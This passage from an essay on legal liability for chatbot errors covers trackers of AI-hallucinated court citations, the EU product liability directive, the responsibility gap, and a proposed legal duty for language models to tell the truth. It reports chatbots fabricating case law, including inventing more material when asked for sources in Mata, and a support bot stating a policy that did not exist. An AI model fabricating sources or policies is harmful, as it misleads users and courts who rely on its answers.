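At the latest pace, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases. Charlotin attributes the fall to better models and thinks the cases are not very numerous overall. But part of the fall is probably due to delays in listing cases. These figures imply that courts had dealt with roughly 1,630 cases by 17 May, when the database listed only 1,455, so about 175 must have been added later. The counts for recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

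The count also depends on what a tracker includes. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 British cases by late October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Charlotin's coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Many of the filings come from people without lawyers, who risk losing their case but not a professional licence.

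### Liability without fault

The liability discussed so far requires carelessness. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, and the European Union has extended this rule to software. Its new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems, whether installed or used online, that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. The Hangzhou judges, by contrast, treated a chatbot as a service and refused to apply product liability.

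Under the directive, an injured person must show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume either point when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use, but a warning can affect how much safety people are entitled to expect.

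The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, which is the only harm that many errors by lawyers, accountants and financial advisers cause. A patient whose chatbot told her to stop a medicine might therefore have a claim, but a passenger who missed a legal deadline would not.

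Even the patient would face a dispute over whether the advice is part of the product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed it had a painful reaction. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product. A chatbot's developer will say that the patient's complaint is about information. The patient can reply that a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, whereas the chatbot's software produced the false advice itself. The directive doesn't clearly settle this, so the courts will probably have to decide.

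The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, which could have helped people with financial losses, but it dropped the plan in 2025. Each country's own law still governs claims for such losses.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. Traditionally, we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour. A programmer who writes every rule can do both. When a machine learns its rules from data, its makers cannot predict what it will do in each case, and its users have even less control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that our usual ideas of responsibility do not fit them.

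Language models fit his description well, since nobody at the company chose to tell the client "three years".

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that people create such gaps in responsibility through the arrangements they make, and can choose different ones. They decide whether to release a machine they cannot fully predict, and they can decide beforehand who answers for it. The law often assigns responsibility this way without requiring that the person controlled the particular event. An employer pays when its driver causes a crash, and in many countries the keeper of a dangerous animal pays when it bites someone.

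A developer can also foresee more than Matthias's argument suggests. It can measure how often its model gives wrong legal answers and train the model to guess less. The company that puts the model on its website can test it on the questions its customers ask. A lawyer who uses it can check its answers against the statute. Each of them can make errors less likely, so each can be careless by failing to do so.

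When an error happens even though everyone took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the client to bear the loss, just as when a careful human lawyer makes an innocent mistake. But one model may give the same wrong deadline to thousands of people. This larger scale is an argument for strict liability or compulsory insurance, since a developer can spread the cost over all its users more easily than one client can absorb it. The counterargument, which the *Walters* judge accepted, is that a developer liable for every error might be unable to offer the product at all.

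### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell are more concerned with the slow accumulation of small errors than with single disasters. They use the term "careless speech" for subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and misleading references that a model produces confidently. Each may do too little harm to any one person to justify a lawsuit, but together they could damage education, science and public debate.

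They found that European law imposes duties to tell the truth only in particular sectors, and proposed requiring developers to make their models more truthful. They relied partly on a German case that held Google responsible for defamatory search suggestions. The Munich ruling moves in the same direction, but it protects people injured by false statements rather than the public's knowledge in general.

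An obvious worry is who would decide what is true. Few people dispute a filing deadline, but historians and economists disagree about much of what users ask. Wachter and her colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide these decisions. Such processes might produce good rules for handling disagreement, but a majority can also be wrong, and a government could use such a duty against opinions it dislikes. American law would be another obstacle, as Hochul's objection to even a warning label suggests.

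A duty never to produce a falsehood would also be impossible to meet without refusing nearly every question. The proposal is more workable as a duty to make serious efforts to avoid falsehoods, which is roughly what the Hangzhou judges required. But it would then be close to ordinary negligence law. The main difference is that a regulator could enforce the duty before anyone had suffered a provable loss.

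*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) does not address the proposal directly, but it warns of an "accuracy paradox", in which people check a system less as it becomes more accurate. The paper supports improving accuracy but argues that regulators should not make it the main test. That objection applies to any duty that developers could satisfy with a benchmark score.

A duty to tell the truth would also be less demanding than a lawyer's duty of care. A chatbot could meet it by giving a true answer to an incomplete question, whereas a lawyer may have to ask for missing facts, such as where the client fell.

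### After the error

When the client discovers the mistake, she will want to know how it happened. Her lawyer can produce his notes and answer questions under oath, though his account may be sincere and still wrong, as John Dean's was. A chatbot's explanation is weaker evidence. In *Mata*, when asked for the judgments it had cited, the chatbot made up more material. The company behind the chatbot may have better evidence than either, including a record of the conversation, the version of the model and its test results, but the client can seldom see it without a court order.

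The client will also want compensation. The lawyer's insurer can pay her without a trial, whereas Moffatt waited 15 months for a few hundred dollars. Fines such as the one in *Mata* punish lawyers without compensating clients. In 2025, Lloyd's of London began to offer some companies insurance against their chatbots' errors through a start-up called Armilla. The insurance pays claims that customers or others bring against the company, so it helps the client only if the company is liable.

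Companies sometimes correct an error quickly once customers complain. In April 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, told a user that each subscription covered only one device. No such policy existed, and a co-founder said so on Reddit. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update its chatbot, but the airline still refused him the refund. From January 2027, Californian businesses that use chatbots for customer service will have to try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Customers will then have someone who can correct a mistake, if they suspect one.

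The ferry client doesn't suspect an error. If her lawyer comes across the two-year rule a month after their meeting, he can phone her, and she can still file in time. If a chatbot made the same error, its developer can correct the answer for every later passenger, and may even have her email address and a record of what the chatbot told her. But the court rulings and bills on chatbots have dealt with warnings before an answer and payment after the damage, and have not required a developer to tell her about the error.
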